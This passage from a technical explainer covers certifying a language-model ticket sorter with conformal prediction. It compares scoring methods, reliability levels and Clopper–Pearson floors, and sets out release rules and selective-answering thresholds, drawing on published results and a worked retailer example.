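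Mouzouni applied all three scores to the same ten replies per question, with a target of 90%. Each cell shows raw coverage, then the average number of answers per set.

| System | Benchmark | Rank | LAC | APS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | GSM8K | 95.6%, 1.00 | 95.2%, 1.00 | 97.6%, 1.15 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | GSM8K | 95.4%, 1.00 | 95.4%, 1.00 | 97.6%, 1.12 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | GSM8K | 95.0%, 1.35 | 92.4%, 1.02 | 96.8%, 1.61 |
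| GPT-4.1 | MMLU | 83.8%, 1.11 | 84.0%, 1.13 | 84.0%, 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | MMLU | 83.8%, 1.12 | 84.2%, 1.13 | 84.2%, 1.13 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | MMLU | 71.2%, 1.17 | 72.0%, 1.20 | 72.0%, 1.20 |

The choice of score hardly matters in most rows. The clearest difference is for GPT-4.1-nano on GSM8K, where LAC met the target with sets about a quarter smaller than the rank score's. The rank score's threshold for this model flipped between 1 and 2, while LAC's threshold can change in steps of a tenth, so its coverage could be closer to 90%. In Mouzouni's simulations, where the true answer probabilities were known, APS covered 90.1% of cases and the rank score covered 94.6%, against a 90% target.

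On MMLU, the LAC and APS thresholds both reach their maximum of τ = 1. More than a tenth of the calibration questions had no acceptable reply and so scored 1, which makes the score at the 90% point 1 as well. No answer can score above 1, so the sets include every observed answer, and coverage computed from the scores alone is 100%. But the sets contained an acceptable answer for only 72% to 84% of the questions. Anyone using these scores should compute coverage from the sets and treat a threshold of 1 as a failure to certify.

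Mouzouni argues for the rank score because it is easy to interpret. A threshold of 2, for example, means "the top two answers". That is a good reason to use it in a certificate, whose reliability level depends only on how many cases score 1. If clerks will work from the lists every day, LAC is worth trying on the same replies, since it needs no extra calls or labels.

### Finer scores from the same replies

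Frequencies from a small sample also produce many ties, and if the threshold falls on a tie, all the tied answers enter the set. Su and colleagues tested how much their added measures of scatter and similarity help on TriviaQA, a dataset of trivia questions. With a permitted error rate of 20%, the sets averaged nearly 6.5 answers with frequency alone and 4.27 with the full score.

The two added measures need weights, so Su and colleagues used a quarter of their labelled questions to choose the weights, half for calibration and the last quarter for testing. A retailer with 99 labelled tickets could hardly spare a quarter of them for choosing weights.

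They also compared their score with simply returning the K most frequent answers, which is the kind of list the rank score produces. These are the average set sizes for Llama-2-13b on TriviaQA:

| Target coverage | Most frequent K answers | Su and colleagues' score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.70 | 2.19 |
| 75% | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| 65% | 1.00 | 0.90 |

For a target of 70%, the most frequent answer alone covered too few questions (66.5%), while the top two covered more than needed (76.4%). Calibration adds a guarantee to a top-K list but doesn't shorten it, so an evaluator calibrating the rank would have to use the top two, with an average of 1.90 answers per question. Su and colleagues' score covered 70.3% of questions with an average of 1.08 answers.

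The average set size can fall below one because some sets are empty. The rank score always gives a set with at least one entry, but a score that compares answers across questions can exclude every reply to a question if the replies are scattered enough. ConU can also return empty sets, and Wang and colleagues suggest passing those questions to experts. An empty set is closer to what people expect of a warning than a flag that appears when all the replies agree.

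The ConU score gives equal weight to an answer's frequency and to its similarity to the other groups, weighted by group size. Wang and colleagues drew ten replies per question from seven models on four sets of questions, two general and two medical. At a 90% target, coverage was between 90.2% and 94.3% in 27 of the 28 combinations of model and question set, and 100% in the other. Average set size ranged from 1.03 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on TriviaQA to 4.28 for the smallest Llama 2 on medical board questions. These results are limited by the assumption that at least one of the ten replies is correct, and by the grading method, which counted an answer as correct if another model rated its similarity to the reference at 0.7 or higher.

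The least uncertain answer in each ConU set was also correct slightly more often than the model's usual single answer. The gains ranged from 0.4 to 5.3 percentage points and were largest on the medical questions.

### Estimating the answers not yet seen

Mouzouni suggests that a sharper flag would need a different score. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) offers one candidate. It adds an "everything else" label to the observed answers. The label means the same as the abstention flag, but its place depends on an estimate of how likely the system is to give an answer it hasn't given yet.

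The estimate comes from the Good–Turing formula, which statisticians have long used for problems such as counting unseen species. If N₁ of the groups among t replies contain exactly one reply, the estimated total probability of all unseen answers is N₁/t. Many one-off answers suggest that other answers have yet to appear. If ten replies form groups of four, two, one, one, one and one, the estimate is 4/10, and if all ten agree, it is zero.

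Each observed answer scores 1 minus its estimated probability, and the label "everything else" scores 2 minus the estimated probability of unseen answers. The label therefore always ranks behind the observed answers, as Mouzouni's flag does. But it scores 1.6 on the scattered ticket and 2 on the unanimous one, so raising the threshold adds it to the sets for scattered tickets first and unanimous ones last.

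On the retailer's 99 tickets, this method would flag nothing at a 10% error rate, because k is 90 and the 94 tickets with an acceptable reply all score at most 1, so the threshold is at most 1. At 5%, k is 95, and the threshold becomes the lowest score among the five failures. If one of those failures had a nine-to-one split, the threshold would be 1.9, and the label would appear only on tickets where at least one queue came up exactly once.

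The three unanimous failures would still go unflagged, because the formula estimates what else the system might answer, not whether its answers so far are right. Noorani and colleagues prove that their method of building sets is optimal if the system's answers have the same distribution as the true ones. A confidently wrong sorter violates that condition, but the coverage guarantee doesn't need it and follows from the same exchangeability argument as before.

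The method also divides a fixed number of queries unevenly, sampling longer where another reply seems likely to contain something new. Noorani and colleagues compared it with *Conformal Language Modeling* and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, after adding the "everything else" label to both. All three used the same average number of queries. The table shows how often the label appeared, so lower is better.

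| Task | Target coverage | Noorani and colleagues | *Conformal Language Modeling* | SCOPE-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 95% | 16% | 70% | 61% |
| Understanding dates | 70% | 25% | 32% | 51% |
| Recognising geometric shapes | 60% | 7% | 40% | 38% |

The advantage is large on two tasks and modest on the dates. It may be partly because the other two methods weren't designed with such a label. The test sets were also small, at 125 to 150 questions, and the label's frequency on GSM8K varied by 14 points or more between random splits for two of the three methods.

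### What access to the model adds

Su and colleagues' results only partly support Mouzouni's view that token probabilities give smaller sets than sampling does. On TriviaQA, their sampling-only score gave smaller sets than all the token-probability methods they tested, at every error rate. On WebQuestions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, the best token-probability method gave smaller sets at a coverage target of 65%, averaging 4.54 answers compared with 5.33 for the sampling-only score, but the sampling-only score gave smaller sets at targets of 60% and below. Token probabilities can be badly calibrated, for example too high for wrong answers, which makes the sets based on them larger than necessary.

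With a fixed list of options, token probabilities have a more dependable advantage because they assign a value to every option, including those that would never turn up in ten replies. Kumar and colleagues' multiple-choice method can therefore rank all four options after a single call, which removes the floor from finite sampling. The sets can still be large if the model often ranks the right option last, but they will reach the target without a flag.

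Open-ended answers have no such list, so even a method with full access to the model usually has to sample candidates and faces the same floor. Better information can still improve the order of the candidates. *Beyond Surface Statistics* uses the model's hidden states, the intermediate values that each layer computes. At every layer, the method measures how much more probable the model's reply is with the question than without it. It then sums this measure over the layers and averages the total with the answer's frequency.

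This made the sets about 14% smaller than those from SConU-Pro, which uses only the model's outputs, on both TriviaQA and CoQA, a dataset of conversational questions. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average set on TriviaQA shrank from 2.30 answers to 1.98. On medical multiple-choice questions the reduction was only about 4%. A retailer could use such a score if it ran an open-weight model on its own servers, but not if it rented its sorter through an API.

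## Setting a release threshold and reading the number

To decide on release, the retailer needs to know how often the sorter's most frequent answer is acceptable. The reliability level estimates this from the same rank scores that give the threshold M.

### How the level follows from the threshold

In the example with 99 labelled tickets, 84 scored 1. At an error tolerance α of 10%, the threshold was the 90th smallest score, which was 2. At a tolerance of 20%, it was the 80th smallest score, which was 1, so the prediction set contained only the most frequent answer. The reliability level is the highest confidence, 1 − α, at which the prediction set contains only that answer.

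Let c be the number of calibration cases that score 1. M equals 1 when the k-th smallest score is 1, which means k is at most c. Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and c is a whole number, this is the same as requiring (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ c. Dividing by n + 1 gives

highest 1 − α = c/(n + 1)

which is 84/100 for the 99 tickets.

The reliability level nearly equals the plain accuracy of the most frequent answer on the same calibration tickets, which is c/n, here 84/99, or 84.8%. The two figures never differ by more than 1/(n + 1), which is one percentage point with 99 cases and 0.2 points with 500.

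### What the conformal sets add to a binomial test

The release decision does not require conformal prediction. The reliability level depends only on how many top answers were acceptable, and anyone with that count can calculate an ordinary binomial confidence interval and reach the same decision. An evaluator who only wants a yes or no on release can therefore skip the thresholds and sets and have a reviewer check one answer per ticket.

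The conformal step is useful when people will work from lists of candidate answers. It determines how long the lists must be, and it can make a system usable even when its top answer isn't reliable enough. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1-nano had a reliability level of 89.8%, which falls short of a 90% requirement. But its prediction sets contained the right answer for 95.0% of the test questions and averaged only 1.35 answers each.

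A binomial bound limits the failure rate of the whole class, while a conformal guarantee applies to the next case. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, compare the two as rival ways to certify how often an AI agent does something unsafe, and report that the conformal bound is tighter. But their conformal bound is a quantile of the individual scores, which for coding tasks are 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe. With 14.2% of the outcomes unsafe and a 95% target, that quantile is 1, so the 15.4% bound they report can't have come from the formula they give.

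### Why the level is not a lower bound

In the first version of the paper, Mouzouni called the reliability level a lower bound on how often the vote would be right on new cases. In the revised version, Mouzouni calls it a point estimate that exceeds the true accuracy about 40% to 47% of the time.

The conformal guarantee holds only if the evaluator chooses α before seeing the scores. The original argument set α to 1 minus the level, which comes from the scores, so the guarantee does not apply. A lucky calibration set produces a higher level, and the guarantee does not correct for this.

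Averaged over many calibration sets, the level is n/(n + 1) times the true accuracy, which makes it slightly cautious. With 500 cases and a true accuracy of 95%, it is about 0.2 points too low on average, but it typically varies by about one point from one calibration set to another. Dividing by n + 1 instead of n is therefore far too small a correction to serve as a safety margin.

The results for GPT-4.1 fall on both sides of the release threshold. The last column shows how often the vote among ten replies was right on the separate test questions.

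| Benchmark | Reliability level | Vote accuracy on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6% | 95.6% |
| TruthfulQA | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| BigBench | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| MMLU | 83.4% | 79.8% |
| HumanEval | 69.9% | 64.6% |

The level was below the test accuracy on three benchmarks and above it on two, by 3.6 points on MMLU and 5.3 on HumanEval. The test accuracies are also estimates, with a standard error of about five points on HumanEval, so the true overshoot could be smaller or larger.

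### Calculating a floor

An evaluator who needs a lower bound can use the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound, which Mouzouni now prints beside each level. Suppose the vote is right on c of n cases. For any true accuracy p, the binomial formula gives the probability of getting c or more right. The floor is the value of p for which

Σ (from i = c to n) C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05

If the true accuracy were below the floor, a result at least this good would occur less than 5% of the time. The calculation therefore puts the floor above the true accuracy in at most 5% of calibration sets, whatever that accuracy is.

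The solution is the 5% quantile of a beta distribution with parameters c and n − c + 1. In a spreadsheet, the formula is BETA.INV(0.05, c, n−c+1). *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) uses the corresponding upper-bound formula for how often a compressed model disagrees with the full-precision original.

GPT-4.1's level on GSM8K is 94.6%, or 474/501, because the vote was right on 474 of 500 questions. Its floor is 92.9%, so it would meet a 94% requirement if the requirement applied to the level, but not if it applied to the floor.

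The gap is much wider with few labels. If 47 of 50 top answers are acceptable, the level is 47/51, or 92.2%, but the floor is only about 85%. A system that gets one case in seven wrong could plausibly produce that result. ReliaSoft's *Non-Parametric Binomial Reliability Demonstration Test* has a worked example for checking a calculation, in which ten failures in 100 trials give a floor of 0.836.

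In its explanation of TrustGate, Cohorte AI uses an example with 49 correct answers out of 50 and calculates the level as 49/(49 + 1), or 98.0%. The denominator should use n = 50, which makes the level 49/51, or 96.1%. The floor is 90.9%, seven points below the 98.0% that the page describes as formally guaranteed.

The textbook interval based on the normal distribution is a poor substitute. If all 50 answers are right, it has zero width, as if there were no uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) measured how often various 95% intervals contain the true accuracy. The t-interval, which is closely related to the textbook interval, contained it 72% of the time with 15 cases and 88% with 50. The Wilson interval, another standard formula, stayed close to 95% at every sample size.

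*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small evaluations. Clopper–Pearson gives a slightly lower floor on accuracy than Wilson, but it is the safer choice for a release decision because its coverage can't fall below 95% at any true accuracy. Wilson's coverage fell to 91% in the worst setting tested.

Clopper–Pearson assumes independent cases, so a burst of complaints about one courier strike makes the floor look firmer than it is.

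### How many labels a 90% requirement needs

For a system that makes no mistakes in n tests, a technical report from JPL, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the formula Rⁿ = 1 − γ, where R is the reliability demonstrated and γ is the confidence. At 95% confidence, demonstrating 90% reliability takes 29 flawless cases, 95% takes 59 and 99% takes 299. These numbers are about three times the minimums for a conformal guarantee at the same levels (9, 19 and 99), because that guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

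Each mistake raises the number of labels the evaluator needs. For a floor of 90%, that number is 46 with one mistake, 61 with two and 76 with three.

Nobody knows in advance how many mistakes there will be, so it's more useful to plan from a guess at the true accuracy. The table shows roughly how many labels a system needs for an 80% chance of reaching a 90% floor.

| True accuracy | Labels needed | Mistakes allowed |
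|---|---|---|
| 99% | 46 | 1 |
| 98% | 61 | 2 |
| 97% | 76 | 3 |
| 96% | 116 | 6 |
| 95% | 179 | 11 |
| 93% | about 550 | about 43 |
| 92% | about 1,300 | about 110 |
| 91% | about 5,300 | about 500 |

*CORE-RL* (2026), which certifies control policies learned by trial and error, describes the same steep rise as the failure rate nears the permitted limit. A retailer that expects its sorter to be 92% accurate would probably find it impractical to prove that the accuracy exceeds 90%. The retailer could lower the requirement or ask the vendor for a better sorter.

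Cohorte AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises using at least 100 questions, half for calibration and half for testing. Measuring the coverage of prediction sets requires a separate test half, but calculating the floor doesn't. With 50 labels, a system can make only one mistake and still reach a 90% floor, so a system with a true accuracy of 97% reaches it 56% of the time. With all 100 labels, the system can make up to four mistakes, and its chance of reaching the floor rises to 82%.

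### What one calibration set guarantees about the lists

The retailer's one calibration set may be unlucky, which is a problem for prediction sets as well as for the reliability level. Mouzouni shows that testing on more questions doesn't help, because the shortfall in coverage depends on the size of the calibration set. With only 20 calibration cases, the revised paper's bound allows coverage to fall as much as 27 points below target.

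The retailer can protect itself by setting a higher threshold. With 199 tickets and a 90% target, the usual threshold is the 180th smallest score. The true coverage of the k-th smallest score can be below 90% only if at least k of the 199 tickets came from the easiest 90% of the class. The chance of this is close to one half for k = 180, but at most 3.4% for k = 187. If the retailer uses the 187th smallest score, it can therefore be at least 95% confident that its lists meet the 90% target. A flagged set still counts as a success when no sample was acceptable.

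The release decision has the same cut-off. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound reaches 90% when at least 187 of the 199 top answers are acceptable. The 187th smallest score is 1 under the same condition.

### A release rule written in advance

A release rule protects the retailer only if nobody can bend it afterwards. If someone can choose the requirement, the exclusions or the confidence level after seeing the results, a borderline sorter will usually pass. The retailer could write this before drawing any tickets:

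1. The system is the vendor's sorter as of 1 March, with production settings. The evaluator sends each ticket ten times and takes the most frequent answer. A fixed random seed breaks ties.
2. The cases are 199 tickets that the evaluator draws at random from February's web-form log, with duplicates left in.
3. A reviewer marks each top answer against the written guide to the queues. Timeouts, unreadable replies and "none of these" count as wrong.
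4. The retailer releases the sorter if at least 187 of the 199 top answers are acceptable. Otherwise it doesn't.
5. There is one test. A changed sorter needs new tickets and a new rule.

Under this rule, a sorter that is right exactly 90% of the time has a 3.4% chance of passing, and one that is right 95% of the time has about an 80% chance. If the retailer instead required a reliability level of 90%, 180 acceptable answers would be enough. The 90% sorter would then have about a 47% chance of passing, and even an 88% sorter would have about a 17% chance.

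*Noisy but Valid* (2026) also treats the decision as a test of the hypothesis that the failure rate exceeds the tolerance, and limits the chance of certifying a bad system. *READY or Not* (2026) sets each system's cut-off on development data, then keeps it fixed for the evaluation on 375 held-out medical cases.

The last point of the rule matters because a vendor who can keep resubmitting a product gets a new chance to pass each time. ReliaWiki's *Non-Parametric Binomial Test Design Example* notes that a product at or below the requirement still has up to a 10% chance of passing a test with 90% confidence. Under the 187 rule, an unchanged 90% sorter has an even chance of passing at least once in 20 tests. Under the 180 rule, it has about an 85% chance of passing at least once in three. Reusing the same tickets is no safer, because the vendor can adjust the sorter to them.

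If the retailer allows three attempts, it can divide the 5% risk by three, which raises the threshold to 189 of 199 on each attempt. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* handles a similar problem, testing several cut-offs on the same data, by choosing the cut-offs first and splitting the risk among them.

Re-running the analysis on the same stored replies can also change a release decision, because the method breaks ties at random. Repeating the tie-breaks moved Mouzouni's published levels by up to 1.2 points. GPT-4.1-nano's 89.8% on GSM8K is 450 out of 501, so one more correct answer would have raised it to 90.02%, enough to pass a 90% requirement.

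TrustGate's automatic release check compares the level, not the floor, with the minimum that the user sets. Cohorte AI writes a 90% minimum as "90" on the package page and as "0.90" in the FAQ. A tool that expects percentages could read 0.90 as 0.9%, so users should confirm that a system known to be bad fails the check.

The documentation also gives two definitions of the level. Cohorte AI's *API Reference* defines it as the largest 1 − α for which coverage holds on the test set. A question counts as covered if any answer in its prediction set is correct, not just the top one. Under that definition, GPT-4.1-nano would qualify for 90% on GSM8K, because its sets of up to two answers covered 95.0% of the questions.

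### Attaching a vote's accuracy to a single reply

The level applies to the most frequent of K answers, but TrustGate's passthrough mode wrongly attaches it to a single reply. In Cohorte AI's example, a single reply to a medical question is labeled 0.946.

That number can be far too high. Suppose that on every ticket the sorter picks the right queue 70% of the time and one particular wrong queue 30% of the time. A vote among ten replies is right about 90% of the time, so the certificate would show roughly that figure, but the reply the customer gets is right only 70% of the time.

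The difference was small in the trial, at most two points for GPT-4.1 on any benchmark. But a retailer can't assume it will be as small for its own sorter. If the retailer plans to make one call per ticket, it should count the labelled tickets whose first reply was acceptable and calculate the floor from that count. The replies are already stored, though a reviewer may have to label a few more of them.

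TrustGate's sampled mode makes K calls per question, so the level matches the procedure if K and the settings are the same as in the evaluation.

### Results of the full trial

Mouzouni tested five models on up to five benchmarks, in fifteen main configurations. The calibration sets had 500 questions each for GSM8K and MMLU, 408 for TruthfulQA, 125 for BigBench and 82 for HumanEval. Each cell shows the reliability level, then the 95% floor.

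| Benchmark | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.6%, 92.9% | 96.0%, 94.5% | 89.8%, 87.5% | 95.4%, 93.8% | 93.8%, 91.9% |
| MMLU | 83.4%, 80.6% | 81.6%, 78.7% | 66.5%, 63.0% | 66.7%, 63.2% | 77.8%, 74.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 96.8%, 95.3% | – | – | 85.3%, 82.4% | 84.8%, 81.8% |
| BigBench | 75.4%, 68.9% | – | – | – | – |
| HumanEval | 69.9%, 61.4% | – | – | – | – |

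The levels run from 66.5% to 96.8%. With a 90% requirement, the same five configurations pass whether the evaluator uses the level or the floor. With a 95% requirement, three pass on the level, but only GPT-4.1 on TruthfulQA passes on the floor. In that configuration, the model graded its own answers.

Small differences between systems mean little. GPT-4.1-mini's lead over GPT-4.1 on GSM8K is seven questions out of 500.

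Even the floors can be too high. GPT-4.1's floor on MMLU was 80.6%, but its vote was right on only 79.8% of the test questions. The 0.8-point gap could easily be chance, since the test figure has a standard error of 1.8 points. It would also be unsurprising for one of the fifteen floors to be too high, since each has up to a 5% chance of that.

Coverage-or-abstain met the 90% target in all fifteen configurations, but raw coverage met it in only eight: all five systems on GSM8K and all three on TruthfulQA. Raw coverage fell short for all five systems on MMLU and for GPT-4.1 on BigBench and HumanEval. On those three benchmarks, GPT-4.1 had a threshold of 2, and 72% to 90% of its sets carried the flag, so most of its sets didn't rule out any answer.

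Mouzouni attributes the shortfalls to questions that the systems couldn't solve, meaning that none of 20 replies was acceptable. On the remaining questions, raw coverage was at least 94.9% in every configuration, so when a system did produce an acceptable answer, it usually ranked near the top. On MMLU, for example, Llama 4 Maverick never gave an acceptable answer to 25.4% of the questions, but its sets covered 99.5% of the others. Coverage on solvable questions can't help with a release decision, though, because without labelling the replies, nobody can tell which new questions are solvable.

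In Mouzouni's 100 random re-splits for the GPT-4.1 models on GSM8K and MMLU, average coverage-or-abstain ranged from 91.7% to 97.9%, depending on the model and benchmark. The standard deviation between splits was 0.4 to 0.7 points for five of the six combinations, and 2.3 points for GPT-4.1-nano on GSM8K, because its threshold switched between 1 and 2.

These small variations understate how much the results would change on new questions, because all 100 splits use the same 1,000 questions. For GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, splitting a fixed pool of that size in half would by itself produce a variation of about 0.7 points, which is what Mouzouni found. Results on fresh sets of 500 test questions would vary by about one point, even with the threshold unchanged.

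Mouzouni also ran a sixth model, GPT-5 mini, on all five benchmarks without extended thinking, and it is an exception to the pattern on solvable questions. Its sets covered only 85.0% of the solvable questions on MMLU and 88.6% on HumanEval, despite thresholds of 3 and 4 respectively. Its acceptable answers evidently often ranked low or appeared only in later replies.

Mouzouni can also no longer check the MMLU figure, because the stored replies for GPT-5 mini are missing on MMLU and BigBench. They are incomplete on GSM8K and TruthfulQA. The replay failed to reproduce six of the 20 configurations exactly. These were the two with no stored replies and four others that gave different results. The code and result summaries are available only on request.

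All six models date from 2025, so the levels are a poor guide to what current systems would score. Every benchmark also consisted of single-turn questions, which the system answers once. The trial didn't include any agent that takes several steps, although the paper's title refers to certifying "AI agents".

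## Deciding case by case whether to act or defer

The retailer can use selective answering, in which the sorter acts alone only when enough of its replies agree, and a person handles every other ticket. Mouzouni uses "consensus strength" for the share of replies that give the most common answer, so a ticket with seven "billing" replies out of ten has a strength of 0.7. The retailer has to choose the minimum strength at which the sorter acts alone.

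### Two error rates from one table

Suppose the retailer has labelled 499 tickets and drawn ten replies to each. Each row of these invented results shows what happens if the sorter answers only when at least that many of the ten replies agree.

| Replies that must agree | Tickets answered | Share answered | Wrong answers | Wrong, among answered | Answered and wrong, among all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
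| 10 | 300 | 60.1% | 6 | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| 9 | 360 | 72.1% | 10 | 2.8% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 410 | 82.2% | 22 | 5.4% | 4.4% |
| 7 | 450 | 90.2% | 36 | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| Any number | 499 | 100% | 60 | 12.0% | 12.0% |

The last two columns count the same mistakes but divide them by different totals. The error rate among answered cases, P(wrong given answered), divides them by the tickets the sorter answered. The joint error rate, P(answered and wrong), divides them by all tickets. The share answered connects the two:

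P(wrong given answered) = P(answered and wrong) / P(answered)

With a threshold of eight, the error rate among answered cases is the joint error rate of 4.4% divided by the 82.2% of cases answered, or 5.4%. The two rates differ much more when a system defers often. If a sorter answers one ticket in ten and gets half of those wrong, its joint error rate is 5%, but its error rate among answered tickets is 50%.

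A retailer budgeting for the total number of misrouted tickets needs the joint rate, while a clerk deciding whether to trust an automatically routed ticket needs the error rate among answered tickets.

Raising the threshold prevents mistakes but takes staff time, and each increase requires more checks per mistake prevented. Going from eight to nine sends 50 more tickets to a person and prevents 12 mistakes, or about four checks per mistake. Going from nine to ten sends 60 more and prevents only four, or 15 checks per mistake.

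### Conformal abstention and conformal risk control

In 2024, Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues introduced conformal abstention for language models. The model rates how similar its own sampled answers are, and the system declines to answer if they differ too much. *Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an application of conformal risk control, which Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and others published in 2022. Conformal risk control limits the average of a chosen loss instead of the chance that a set misses the right answer.

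For the retailer, the procedure has four steps:

1. For each calibration ticket and each candidate threshold λ, record a loss of 1 if the sorter would answer and be wrong. Otherwise record 0.
2. Average the losses at each threshold to get R(λ).
3. Choose the lowest λ for which n/(n + 1) × R(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.
4. Answer a new ticket only if its agreement is at least λ.

When each loss is either 0 or 1, the third step reduces to (wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. At a tolerance of 5%, a threshold of eight passes (23/500, or 4.6%) but a threshold of seven fails (37/500, or 7.4%). So the sorter answers when at least eight replies agree, which happens for 82% of the tickets.

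The added 1 allows for the worst case, in which the sorter gets the new ticket wrong. If the retailer also knew the new ticket's loss, it could choose the lowest threshold at which the average loss over all 500 tickets was at most 5%. Under exchangeability, the new ticket's expected loss at that threshold would also be at most 5%. The actual procedure counts the new ticket as a mistake, so its threshold is at least as high. Raising the threshold can turn an answered mistake into a deferral but never the reverse, so the expected loss stays at or below 5%.

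This argument doesn't work for the error rate among answered tickets, because a higher threshold can remove more right answers than wrong ones. In the example, the threshold of eight keeps the joint error rate within 5%, but the observed error rate among answered tickets is 5.4%. Like coverage, the guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets.

### Testing several thresholds

To limit the error rate among answered tickets, the retailer can test each threshold as if it were a separate release decision. It assumes that the true error rate at that threshold is 5% and calculates the binomial probability of seeing no more mistakes than it did. A small probability is evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

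The probability is 0.7% for a threshold of ten (six mistakes in 300) and 2.7% for nine (ten mistakes in 360). A threshold of eight can't pass, because its observed error rate is above 5%.

As with repeated attempts at a release test, the retailer can divide the permitted risk by the number of candidate thresholds, which is called the Bonferroni correction. With five candidates and a total risk of 5%, each must pass its test at the 1% level. Only the threshold of ten does, so the sorter answers 60% of tickets.

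Testing thresholds in a fixed order usually wastes less of the allowed 5% risk than dividing it among them. The retailer starts with the strictest threshold, tests each one at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The thresholds of ten and nine matching replies pass and eight fails, so the sorter answers when at least nine replies agree, which happens on 72% of tickets. The retailer doesn't need to divide the risk because the procedure can select a bad threshold only if the first bad one it reaches passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. The retailer has to fix the candidate thresholds and their order before looking at the results.

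These tests need more labels than conformal risk control. With 99 tickets in the same proportions, about 60 would be unanimous, and a single mistake among them would fail the first test.

### Adaptive conformal semantic entropy

*LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) bases its score on the entropy of the answer groups rather than on agreement counts. It scales the entropy to a value u from 0 to 1, then increases u when the groups look fragile, for example because the largest group is small or its members differ in meaning. The adjustment multiplies the odds, u/(1 − u), by a factor between 1 and 2.

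In one illustration, nine of ten replies name Sydney as the capital of Australia and one names Canberra. The entropy score is 0.55, under the cut-off of 0.58, so without adjustment the system would answer "Sydney". The adjustment raises the score to 0.62, above the cut-off, so the system abstains. If all ten replies had named Sydney, the entropy would have been zero. The adjustment multiplies the odds, which would have stayed at zero, so the system would have answered "Sydney".

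On TriviaQA, the adjustment raised the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.88. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The adjusted score is therefore useful for ranking questions, but its guarantee is not the one most users would want.

The theorem shows that the system accepts at least a fraction 1 − α of the cases where its answer is correct. This limits unnecessary deferrals, whereas the limit described in the abstract is on the error rate among accepted answers. The procedure sets the cut-off using only the correctly answered calibration questions, so the number of wrong answers doesn't affect the cut-off.

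In the retailer's table, the sorter's top answer is acceptable for 439 tickets, and keeping 90% of them requires a threshold of seven. At that threshold, 8.0% of answered tickets get a wrong answer. If the calibration set contained another 100 tickets with unanimous wrong answers, the threshold would still be seven, but the error rate among answered tickets would be 25%.

Karimi and colleagues report error rates within α. For α of 5%, 10% and 20%, the system accepted 55.4%, 75.8% and 89.4% of questions, and 4.4%, 8.8% and 17.8% of the accepted answers were wrong. But these acceptance rates don't fit the published rule, under which a larger α lowers the cut-off for uncertainty and so should make the system accept fewer questions. Anyone who needs to limit errors among answered cases should keep the score and calibrate it by testing thresholds.

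### Randomised and bootstrapped risk control

Pang and colleagues modify conformal risk control to make the threshold less sensitive to individual calibration cases. They divide the cases into G equal batches. One version resamples cases within each batch (bootstrapping), and the other gives the cases in each batch random weights that add up to 1. Both versions average the resulting losses and use the same inequality as before, with G in place of n.

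The randomly weighted version gave the steadiest thresholds in their tests, but batching increases the correction for the new case. With 500 cases in 50 batches of ten, the correction grows from 1/501 to 1/51, or from 0.2 to about 2 percentage points. At the retailer's error rates, a threshold of eight would no longer meet the 5% tolerance, and the sorter would have to use nine.

The experiments used four sets of open-domain questions, with some deliberately noisy answers mixed in. Each answer had a severity between 0 (matched a reference answer) and 1 (unrelated). The loss was the severity if the system released the answer and zero if it withheld it, so here too the guarantee limits a joint measure of release and severity.

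The table shows how much lower the average severity was among released answers than among withheld ones.

| Score that decides release | α = 5% | α = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model's grade, fixed cut-off | 9.7% | 9.0% |
| Judge model's grade, calibrated cut-off | 78.3% | 46.5% |
| Similarity to the other replies, calibrated cut-off | 96.7% | 86.0% |

Similarity to the other replies separated good answers from bad ones better than the judge did. Part of this advantage may come from the added noise, since odd answers stand out from the rest. The comparison doesn't report the share of answers released, so a retailer couldn't use it to estimate how much work staff would still have to do.

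### Calibrating the output of a debate

Some systems have several models debate a question before answering. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) calibrate the result of such a debate instead of the individual models. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B debated multiple-choice questions for four rounds. In each round, every model saw a summary of the previous round and gave a probability for each option.

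The method averages the three models' probabilities and scores each option as 1 minus its average. Ordinary conformal calibration then sets a cut-off for each round. If only one option is within the cut-off, the system acts on it. If several are, a person gets the list. If none is, a person reviews the question from scratch.

If the system acts only when its prediction set contains a single option, every wrong action is a coverage failure. With 95% coverage at a round fixed in advance, the joint error rate (how often the system acts and is wrong, across all questions) is therefore at most 5%. The error rate among only the questions it acts on can exceed 5%. The guarantee doesn't apply if the system stops at the first round that produces a single option, because that round depends on the data.

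The main trial used 4,158 test questions from eight subjects in MMLU-Pro. After the last round, the models agreed unanimously on 4,020 questions and were wrong on 586 (14.6%) of them. Debate contributed to these errors. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and on 24% of these they ended up agreeing unanimously on a wrong answer.

With a 95% coverage target, the final sets contained more than one option for 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers and 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. Deferring these would cut the error rate among unanimous answers from 14.6% to about 4%, but it would send 39% of them to a person.

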